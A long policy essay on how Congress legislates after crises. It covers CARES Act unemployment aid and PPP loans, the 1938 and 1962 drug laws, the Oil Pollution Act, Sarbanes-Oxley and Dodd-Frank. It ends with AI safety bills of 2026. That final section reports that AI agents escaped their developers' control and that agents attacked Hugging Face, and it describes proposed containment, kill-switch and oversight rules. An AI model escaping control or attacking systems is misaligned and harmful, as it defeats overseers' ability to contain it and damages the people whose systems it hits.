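| Weekly wage before the layoff | $500 | $1,600 |
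| State benefit | $250 | $800 |
| State benefit plus $600 | $850 | $1,400 |
| Share of former wage | 170% | 88% |
| Share once the $600 ended | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week in such a state would receive more than their old wage. In Mississippi, which capped state benefits at $235 a week, both workers would get $835, which is 167 percent of the cook's wage and 52 percent of the engineer's.

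Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated in spring 2020 that 68 percent of eligible unemployed workers would receive more in benefits than they had earned at work, and that the median worker would receive 134 percent of their former pay. *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) gives a later estimate of 145 percent for the median worker and more than 200 percent for a typical worker in the lowest-paid fifth. Cooks and cashiers who kept their jobs, often at some risk to their health, could earn less than laid-off colleagues received in benefits.

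Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, foresaw this problem and proposed the wage limit as an amendment. The Senate split 48 to 48, short of the 60 votes the amendment needed. If the states' estimate was right, most of them could not have done the calculation the limit required until autumn, and the supplement was due to end in July.

### Hardship, work and fraud

States paid $572 billion in unemployment benefits in 2020, more than twice that year's stimulus payments to households. Expanded benefits lowered the official poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points, and by 2.5 points among Black households. The true effect was probably larger, because the survey behind the official rate captured only 40 percent of the benefits.

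Using JPMorgan Chase account records, Ganong and other researchers found that spending by jobless workers rose more than 20 percent when the $600 arrived, while people with jobs were spending less than usual. The records exclude anyone who received benefits on a prepaid card, which is how about half of the money was paid in 2020, but the sample's income and benefit levels resemble those in national data.

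By the end of April 2020, states had paid only 47 percent of the initial unemployment claims filed that year. Workers who waited a month longer than others for benefits cut their spending by 10 percentage points more.

The delays were longer where states had to build something new. The first $600 supplement went out 25 days after the act passed. The first payment from Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered self-employed and gig workers excluded from ordinary unemployment insurance, took 38 days. That was quick, since states normally get two years to adapt to new unemployment rules. But recipients of the new programme typically waited six or seven weeks, compared with about three for people on regular benefits.

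Critics feared that such generous benefits would stop people from looking for work, but Ganong and colleagues report that the $600 reduced employment by less than 0.8 percent. More than half of its recipients returned to work before it ended, most of them to jobs that paid less than the benefit. This result may not carry over to layoffs caused by AI, because a company that has automated a job has no reason to recall the person who did it. In the second quarter of 2020, by contrast, about 70 percent of people who left unemployment went back to their old employer, up from about 20 percent before the pandemic.

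Speed also led to large losses from fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that false claimants took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. States had recovered only $1.2 billion of it. The estimate is based on a sample of payments and a statistical model. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that the estimate was probably too high but did not deny that fraud had been rampant early in the pandemic.

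At first, applicants to the new programme for the self-employed only had to declare that COVID-19 had stopped them working. Regular unemployment insurance asks the former employer to confirm a claim, but a freelance driver has no employer to ask. Many states had also relaxed their other checks to pay faster. By GAO's highest estimate, about 15 percent of the money went to fraud. Slower checks would have saved billions of dollars but left more honest claimants without income in April and May.

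### A Paycheck Protection loan, from application to forgiveness

For small businesses, Congress adapted a loan-guarantee scheme that the Small Business Administration (SBA) already ran through banks. The resulting Paycheck Protection Program took its first applications on April 3, a week after the signing.

A business with up to 500 employees could ask a bank to lend it two and a half months of payroll, up to $10 million. It did not have to offer collateral or show that it could not borrow elsewhere. The owner had to certify in good faith that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary, but the CARES Act, *Public Law 116–136* (U.S. Congress, 2020), set no minimum loss of sales. The government guaranteed the whole loan, so the bank risked very little if the borrower failed. The government also paid the bank a fee for each loan it made, from 5 percent on loans up to $350,000 down to 1 percent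 on those of $2 million or more.

The borrower then had eight weeks, which Congress later extended to 24, to spend the money on wages, mortgage interest, rent and utilities. It could ask the bank to forgive the part of the loan spent this way. The forgivable amount shrank if the business had cut staff or wages. Once the bank and the SBA had settled the amount, the SBA had 90 days to repay the bank, and the borrower had up to ten years to repay the rest.

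The Paycheck Protection Program's first $349 billion ran out in thirteen days, and Congress added more. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) found that 93 percent of small businesses eventually received at least one loan. It estimates that the programme preserved two to three million job-years of employment over fourteen months, at a cost of $170,000 to $257,000 each. Only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to the firms' owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers.

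The money outside this low share may still have helped, since a restaurant that avoids bankruptcy can rehire its staff later. But most of the aid went to businesses that would have kept most of their workers anyway. Autor and colleagues attribute this to the lack of administrative systems that could quickly identify firms in distress. Other rich countries had such systems and targeted their aid better. Unemployment insurance had a similar weakness, but it did direct money to people who were out of work.

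### Conditions on large companies

Congress gave the Treasury $500 billion to support larger businesses, states and cities. A company that borrowed directly from the Treasury could not buy back its shares or pay dividends until a year after it had repaid the loan. It also had to keep at least 90 percent of its March 24 workforce until the end of September, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling (2020). Anyone at the company who had earned more than $425,000 in 2019 could not be paid more than they had earned that year. For those who had earned more than $3 million, pay was capped at $3 million plus half of the excess, so an executive who had earned $9 million could receive at most $6 million.

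These conditions were clear and easy to check, but they covered a small part of the fund. The act set aside $46 billion for direct Treasury loans to airlines and companies important to national security. The other $454 billion backed lending programmes at the Federal Reserve. In those programmes, the limits on buybacks, dividends and pay applied only to direct loans to companies, and the Treasury Secretary could waive them if he was willing to explain why to two congressional committees. The limits did not apply when the Federal Reserve bought large companies' bonds on the open market.

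The employment condition was weaker still outside the Treasury's own loans. Congress told the Secretary to "endeavor to seek" a lending programme for mid-sized businesses that would keep 90 percent of their workers, not move jobs abroad and stay neutral in union campaigns. The next clause let the Federal Reserve design its own programme for similar businesses on other terms. The Federal Reserve did so, and asked borrowers only to make reasonable efforts to keep their staff. Something similar had happened in 2008, when the Treasury switched to a form of aid that its duty to help homeowners did not cover.

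### The oversight bodies

The act created a special inspector general for the Treasury's fund and a five-member congressional commission. Jenner & Block's *An Analysis of the Historic CARES Act* (2020) describes both as "nearly exact copies" of the bodies that monitored the 2008 rescue. Negotiators had five days to write the law and already had a tested model to use. Democrats had wanted a panel with subpoena power over the administration's whole pandemic response, an aide told Good Morning America (*Senate hopes to pass bipartisan stimulus Wednesday*, 2020). Congress instead added a Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, made up of inspectors general from existing departments.

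President Trump began to weaken these arrangements on the day he signed them. Under the act, the special inspector general had to tell Congress "without delay" if an agency unreasonably refused to hand over information. In the White House's *Statement by the President*, Trump wrote that his administration would not let the inspector general send such reports without presidential supervision. He also wrote that he would treat consulting Congress about the committee's senior staff as optional, though the act required it. A signing statement cannot change a statute, but a president can use one to tell officials how he expects them to apply the law. Government Executive (2020) reported that when an interviewer asked Mnuchin whether the inspector general could report to Congress, he left the question "to the lawyers".

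On March 30 the inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, to lead the new committee. A week later Trump replaced him as acting inspector general. Only a serving inspector general could lead the committee, so Fine lost that role too. Congress had made the committee's leadership depend on a job that the president controlled, so Trump did not have to dismiss anyone from the committee itself.

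The other two bodies started slowly. The Senate did not confirm a special inspector general until June, and congressional leaders never agreed on a chair for the commission. The committee, whose members already had offices, investigators and legal powers, recovered best, and in July 2025 Congress extended it to 2034.

### Aid that ended by the calendar

The $600 supplement ended on July 31, 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent. The House had voted in May to extend it to January, but Senate Republicans objected that it discouraged work. For a worker on median pay, the share of former wages that benefits replaced fell by nearly 90 percentage points, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates*. Trump used disaster-relief money to fund a smaller supplement for a few weeks in the autumn.

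The programme for the self-employed and the extra weeks of benefits were due to end on December 31. The Congressional Budget Office was forecasting 10.2 percent unemployment for early 2021, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains* pointed out. Congress renewed both at the last moment and added a $300 supplement, which lasted until September 2021.

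By then, 26 states thought the end dates were too late, and they withdrew from some or all of the federal benefits in June or July. Employers had about eight million vacancies, and many blamed the payments. But ending the payments early did little to fill jobs. Over the next eight weeks, affected workers lost an average of $1,385 in benefits and gained $93 in earnings, so their spending fell by a fifth. Congress could have tied the supplement to the unemployment rate automatically, but it chose calendar dates.

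### The same channels after AI layoffs

If AI caused mass layoffs, Congress could probably get a flat supplement to most unemployed workers within about a month, because states have done it before. The current unemployment insurance bills would depend on the same state offices. A flat sum would suit those laid off less well than it did in the pandemic if many of them were professionals. Most people who lost their jobs in the pandemic were low-paid service workers, for whom $600 a week was a lot of money. Under the 2020 rules, a programmer who had earned $2,500 a week would receive 57 percent of that in Massachusetts and 33 percent in Mississippi. Freelance designers and translators would again need a separate programme, and proof of lost work would again be a problem.

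No comparable system exists for AI safety duties. Payroll conditions worked tolerably well in the Paycheck Protection Program because wages leave records and banks already handled the paperwork. A bank cannot judge whether a developer has tested a frontier model properly. CAISI has people who can evaluate models, but it is not an enforcement agency, and a new office could spend its first months without a director. A crisis bill that ordered audits might therefore produce few of them for a year or more. Even incident reporting, which is easier to start, would need an office that could penalise companies for withholding reports.

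Expiry dates could help safety provisions in one respect, because each renewal of temporary aid would give the sponsors of a safety bill another chance to attach it. Congress renewed the pandemic benefits in December 2020 as part of the annual spending law, a must-pass bill that also carried many measures unrelated to the pandemic. Temporary aid after AI layoffs would create similar deadlines.

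## Safety laws passed after disasters, and whether haste made them worse

The bank rescue and the CARES Act mostly moved money and did little to prevent the next crisis. After other shocks, Congress has imposed strict safety rules on industries that had resisted them for years, as it did with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In each case a bill was already before Congress when the disaster became known.

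| Law | Already drafted | Added after the disaster | Lost | Time from disaster to signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | Wider powers over labels, harmful drugs, cosmetics and advertising, and quality grades for food | Safety review of new drugs before sale | Control of advertising, and the food grades | About eight months |
| Drug Amendments of 1962 | Proof that drugs work, and measures to lower prices | Controls on testing new drugs in people | Most of the price measures | About three months from the first American news reports |
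| Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Rules on who pays for spills | Double hulls for tankers | Preemption of state law, which oil companies wanted | Almost 17 months |

### The poisonous medicine of 1937

Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor and former health commissioner of New York City, introduced the first version of the 1938 law in June 1933. Under the existing law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not stop the sale of a lethal drug if its label was accurate. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers, a law professor who helped write the bill, blames its slow progress partly on newspapers and magazines, which feared for their advertising revenue and told the public almost nothing about the bill. Copeland dropped the bill's proposed food grades in 1934, largely to reduce opposition from publishers, who earned money from advertisements for branded food.

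In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze. Its laboratory had tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal case. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

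A bill was ready in 1937, but Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman responded to the deaths by adding what became its most important safety provision. A company had to send the government its safety tests before selling a new drug, and it could begin selling after 60 days unless officials objected. The 1933 bill had contained nothing like this. Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed that bill, because it mainly let officials act against dangerous drugs already on sale. He also thought a broader licensing system would have been politically impossible.

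Even after the disaster, Congress weakened other parts of the original bill. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, it left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which in most cases could only order an advertiser to stop. Apple growers, who disliked limits on insecticide residues, persuaded the House to add a clause making it easier for any of more than 80 federal trial courts to block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture warned that the old law would be better than a new one with this clause, and negotiators softened the clause. The new-drug rule took effect when President Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, 1938, and most of the act took effect a year later.

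### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

Lehnhard (1973) explains in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that the 1938 law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked, although the FDA considered effectiveness when it judged safety. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted to add that requirement, but his main concern was drug prices. After hearings that began in 1959, he proposed cutting the exclusive period of a drug patent from 17 years to three, after which the company would have had to license competitors for a fee.

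Kefauver had won little support for this by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. The drug was not on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed it, had kept asking for more evidence of safety. Congressional leaders quickly agreed on a compromise, and both chambers passed it unanimously. According to an FDA oral history, Congress deleted most of Kefauver's pricing amendments and would probably have passed no law without the tragedy.

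The new law required the FDA to approve each drug before sale, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because 60 days had passed. Companies also had to submit results from animal tests before testing a drug on people. Time's *Medicine* (1962) predicted that prices would not fall and that some drugs might cost a few cents more.

The requirement to prove that drugs were effective had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. It survived because it was already in the bill and matched the public's demand for stricter control of drugs. The proposal for shorter patents was dropped because it did not meet that demand and threatened the companies' profits far more.

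### The Exxon Valdez and double hulls

Congress had been considering bills on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. Representative Walter Jones introduced another on March 16, 1989, according to NOAA, the federal ocean agency. Eight days later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil.

The Senate passed its bill that August and the House passed its own in November, but the negotiators then made little progress. In June 1990, The Texas Observer (1990) blamed two disputes. Oil companies opposed a requirement for double hulls, which put a second steel layer between the cargo and the sea, and they wanted federal law to override strict state rules on liability. *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) suggested that two more tanker accidents that month, off New York and Galveston, might be the push Congress needed. President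 Bush signed the act on August 18.

The final law required double hulls but gave smaller ships longer to comply, according to The New York Times. It left state rules in place. Preemption, or whether federal law should override those rules, was one of the last issues the negotiators settled. Disagreement over it had helped delay the oil bill for months, and a single disaster was not enough to resolve it. The FRONTIER Act also contains a preemption provision, so its sponsors should expect a similar delay even after a serious incident.

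### Why these bills passed

All three disasters involved the products or ships that the pending bills would regulate, so nobody had to explain, for example, why a drug bill was a suitable response to a poisonous drug. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on lawmaking after environmental crises, gives two other examples. Contamination at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, led to the Superfund law on toxic waste. The gas leak at Bhopal in India led to an American law giving the public the right to know about hazardous chemicals.

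Scholars call this the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) presents it as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation in their own interest. The drug laws partly fit both accounts. The deaths forced Congress to act and to add a duty that directly addressed them, but industry still defeated the measures on advertising and prices, which the disasters gave the public no new reason to demand.

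If AI follows this pattern, an incident would probably do more to help pass a duty that could plausibly have prevented it than to help pass the rest of a safety bill.

### Romano's case against Sarbanes-Oxley

The drug and oil laws took months to finish. Critics of hasty legislation usually point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The House passed a bill in April, but the Senate waited until the WorldCom scandal broke in June. President Bush signed the act on July 30, with midterm elections approaching.

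Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examines four of its requirements:

- Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees a company's audit.
- A company may not buy certain other services, such as designing its financial computer systems, from the firm that audits it.
- A company may not lend money to its executives.
- Top executives must certify the financial statements.

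Reformers had promoted several of these ideas for years, so researchers had already studied some of them. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent and one had mixed results. Romano considered three of the other five unreliable. A few studies found that financial expertise on the committee mattered more than complete independence, but Congress required companies only to disclose whether they had an expert.

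The ban on loans to executives shows how little debate some provisions received. Both chambers' bills would only have required companies to disclose such loans. Senators Charles Schumer and Dianne Feinstein then offered an amendment to ban them, and the Senate adopted it without discussion.

The limit on auditors' other services is harder to judge. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, sought a complete ban for years but had to settle for a partial one in 2000. Congress went further within weeks of the WorldCom scandal. Romano argues that the crisis removed opposition that might have improved the law. But accounting firms earned fees from these services, so their success in resisting a complete ban in 2000 doesn't prove that the ban was a bad idea.

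Romano's evidence shows that Congress paid little attention to whether its remedies worked, but it covers only part of the act. Romano did not assess the new board that oversees auditors, or the requirement to disclose more about off-balance-sheet deals, which Enron had used to hide debt. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the studies, because a well-run company may be more likely to appoint expert directors. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepts that the drafting was uneven but argues that the act seems to have improved corporate governance.

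The FRONTIER Act would require independent AI auditors, but an auditor who doesn't understand frontier models might miss a dangerous flaw that a less independent expert would find.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs objects to the lasting effect of crisis laws on the size and power of government. His *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* argues that an emergency produces "a virtual free-for-all" of plans to expand the state. Government shrinks when the crisis ends, but not to its earlier size, so each crisis works like a ratchet. Econlib gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

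Other countries complicate the theory. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The American record is also mixed. The Treasury's power to buy assets from banks expired, but most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers became permanent.

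The drug and oil laws lasted, as Higgs would predict, but nobody had meant them to be temporary. Poisonous drugs are just as dangerous after a crisis ends. Permanence is a drawback mainly when a rule is bad, so Romano's argument matters more here than Higgs's. Romano later combined the two criticisms in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, arguing that crisis laws contain poorly fitted remedies and are very hard to repeal. Romano proposes giving financial rules expiry dates and testing them by experiment.

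### Coffee's reply and the weakening of Dodd-Frank

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks reformers have more reason to worry about rules disappearing than about haste. Investors are numerous and scattered, and few have enough at stake to lobby Congress, while banks are well organised and lobby all the time. In his view, only a crisis makes the public angry enough for a politician to defeat the banks, so waiting for a calmer moment usually means getting no law.

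The industry regains its advantage once the public loses interest. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) describes what Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a reform passes, regulators implement it with growing hesitation and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually cuts it back. Even groups that normally represent investors may side with the industry, because limits on risk can reduce lending and employment.

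Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform, has largely followed this course. Regulators had relaxed its rules on executive pay by 2012. In December 2014, Congress used a must-pass spending bill to repeal most of a rule that kept certain risky derivatives out of federally insured banks. Coffee (2018) describes American financial lawmaking since 2012 as almost entirely deregulatory, and notes the rollback of stress tests, which may have been Dodd-Frank's most useful part.

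The largest legislative cut came in May 2018, in the same law that gave consumers free credit freezes. The law raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure, although the bank's managers had also mismanaged a basic interest-rate risk.

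SPERI's *Dodd-Frank* argues that financial companies' opposition to the Dodd-Frank Act's consumer protection bureau was ineffective because they disagreed about what they wanted. But in 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding almost in half through the One Big Beautiful Bill.

Romano and Coffee are both partly right about how long crisis laws last. Dodd-Frank remains law, but Congress and regulators have weakened parts of it. Sarbanes-Oxley survived with fewer changes, mainly exemptions for small and newly public companies. The double-hull rule and the FDA's review of new drugs have lasted better than the stricter supervision of mid-sized banks. An inspector can see whether a ship has a second hull, and a company cannot sell a new drug without approval. Supervision depends much more on how strict officials choose to be. If that difference explains the record, an AI law with a fixed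 reporting deadline should last better than one that requires regulators to watch developers closely.

### What the laws cost and what they achieved

The new-drug rule of 1938 has the best record, although Congress added it in a hurry. Review under the rule kept thalidomide off the US market until evidence of birth defects appeared. The drug caused 17 known cases in the United States, compared with thousands abroad. Cato Institute (2024) objects that the FDA did not discover the danger itself, but learned about the birth defects when the public did, and that the manufacturer then withdrew its application.

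The evidence on the 1962 amendments is more divided. According to the FDA, experts who later reviewed medicines introduced between 1938 and 1962 found that about 40 percent of those on the market were not effective. But the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Part of that fall began before the law passed, and some of the missing drugs might have been useless. *Orphans in the Market* links the cost of the new trials to the idea of "orphaned" drugs, which companies do not develop because too few patients need them.

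The animal tests seem a weaker response to thalidomide. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 testing rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. It does cause them in rabbits, so the value of the test depended on which species was used.

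Double hulls reduced spills by roughly as much as officials had hoped. A Coast Guard report, cited in Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, estimated that a double hull could have reduced the *Exxon Valdez* spill by up to 60 percent. In 2011 Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents but only 20 percent in barge accidents. It is less clear whether double hulls were worth the expense, and a 1996 analysis by Scott Brown and Ian Savage concluded that they were not. Edelman had warned that the act's liability rules might keep foreign oil importers away from American ports, but oil imports kept growing until 2005.

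The 1990 law also required a review, after five years, of how the double-hull rule had affected safety and the shipping industry. This safeguard is much like the one Romano recommends for crisis laws, and it led to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998).

In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not firmly establish that the act was the cause. Compliance was expensive at first, especially for small companies, but became cheaper over time. Much of the expense came from a rule on internal controls, which is not one of the four provisions Romano examined.

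These results don't support a simple rule that hasty provisions are worse. Congress added both the new-drug review and the ban on executive loans during a crisis, but only the drug review has a strong case behind it. The requirement to prove that drugs are effective had years of preparation and is still controversial.

### The harm done while bills waited

This comparison has a selection problem. Economists can study the compliance costs of a law that passed, because companies record them, but they seldom estimate the harm done while a bill sat in committee.

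Such an estimate would have to include the harm done while a bill is being debated. While Congress debated the drug bill of 1933, people were going blind and dying from dinitrophenol, another new drug. Banbar, made from horsetail weed, was on sale as a treatment for diabetes. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin could die. The government prosecuted Banbar's producer under the old law and lost.

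An earlier law would not have prevented all of this harm. Copeland's original bill did not provide for review of new drugs, and a bill that dealt only with liability for oil spills would not have required a double hull on the *Exxon Valdez*. If Congress had passed either bill early, it might also have been reluctant to reopen the subject after the disaster.

The comparison also leaves out crisis bills that failed. Some of them may have been worse than anything Congress passed, and leaving them out makes crisis lawmaking look better than it is.

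A fair test would compare each crisis law with what Congress would have done without the crisis. In 1962 the alternative was probably no new drug law for some time. For the 1938 law, Cavers believed that Congress would have passed something anyway, but that it risked being too weak to protect consumers.

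## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to proposed laws

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and in September industry insiders gave dire warnings about the most capable models. Congress already had a bipartisan AI bill in draft, much as it had drug bills in 1937 and 1962. By early December it had passed no comprehensive AI law, but the proposed bills had become much stricter. Their texts show which parts changed and roughly when.

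### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before introducing it as a bill. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft had separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation.

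Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the frontier title would have required large developers to undergo regular audits, publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to CAISI, which would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

In exchange for these duties, the federal law would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a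 "generational mistake".

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) turns the frontier part of that draft into a bill. The same six sponsors introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. They left out the other three titles, including the one on the workforce. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and advocates with improving the text.

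The June draft put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The July bill covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A young company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion of AI spending would have avoided those duties under the June draft, but not under the July bill.

The July text, as Representative Trahan's office published it, also has flaws that more time might have removed. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model, but could not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. The text also repeatedly cites lettered subsections in a list of definitions that is numbered. A court could easily work out what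 these citations mean, but they suggest that the draft was turned into a bill in a hurry.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That summer, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was probably the escape that Representative Houchin cited when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, since Houchin said it had happened that week. If so, it came too late to influence much of the bill, because the printed text is dated July 22.

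Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report such an attack to the government, because loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident whatever the damage. The Secretary of Commerce could have ordered a halt only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent, and an attack on one company's systems would not normally meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The Secretary would have had to argue that the escaped agents could go on to do far more harm.

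Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, responded in August by pushing to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. This is the clearest link between an incident and a proposed provision in 2026. Like the safety review for new drugs that Copeland and Chapman added after the poisonings of 1937, the containment language was a direct response to what had just gone wrong.

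Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The September warnings

The warnings from industry brought more members of Congress into the debate. House Democrats asked to delay the coming recess. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced an AI oversight bill less than three months later.

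On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter that ARI (2026) published. The groups cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts, and asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They said whistleblower protections deserved attention but did not include them in their minimum demands.

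Other members already had bills, or soon produced them:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to run a testing programme for advanced AI. They pressed leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed that powerful models have a "kill switch" and that the Department of Homeland Security be able to order shutdowns.
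- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as reported by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- A group of senators proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

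Including the FRONTIER Act, which relies on the Commerce Department, these proposals would have put five agencies in charge. The alarm had led many legislators to sponsor bills, but they had not agreed on who should regulate AI, or how. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on another bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it.

The leaders who controlled the floor were also unconvinced. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) concluded that action before the midterms looked unlikely, and no comprehensive statute followed.

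### A developer's draft

Meanwhile, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was showing members of Congress its own confidential draft bill. Politico obtained a copy in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

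The July FRONTIER Act uses similar figures but covers more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. Like the bills in Congress at the time, the draft would override some state laws.

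Anthropic said the draft represented proposals it had been making since June. The ideas therefore predate the September warnings and probably the attack on Hugging Face. One of the companies Congress wants to regulate also has legislative text ready to offer in a crisis.

### The bills on the table in December

On November 19, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service reported that they released a full discussion draft on December 2 and that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act.

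*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three proposals. The table lists them alongside the FRONTIER Act of July.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws | Overrides new state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |
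| Who tests or checks models | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halt orders |
| Limits on automated AI research | None | None | None | CAISI can set them |

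The last row is new in American legislation. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI make a company accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. The concern is that AI systems might do the research that produces better AI systems, speeding up progress until people can no longer follow it. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI, which today cannot enforce anything, could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

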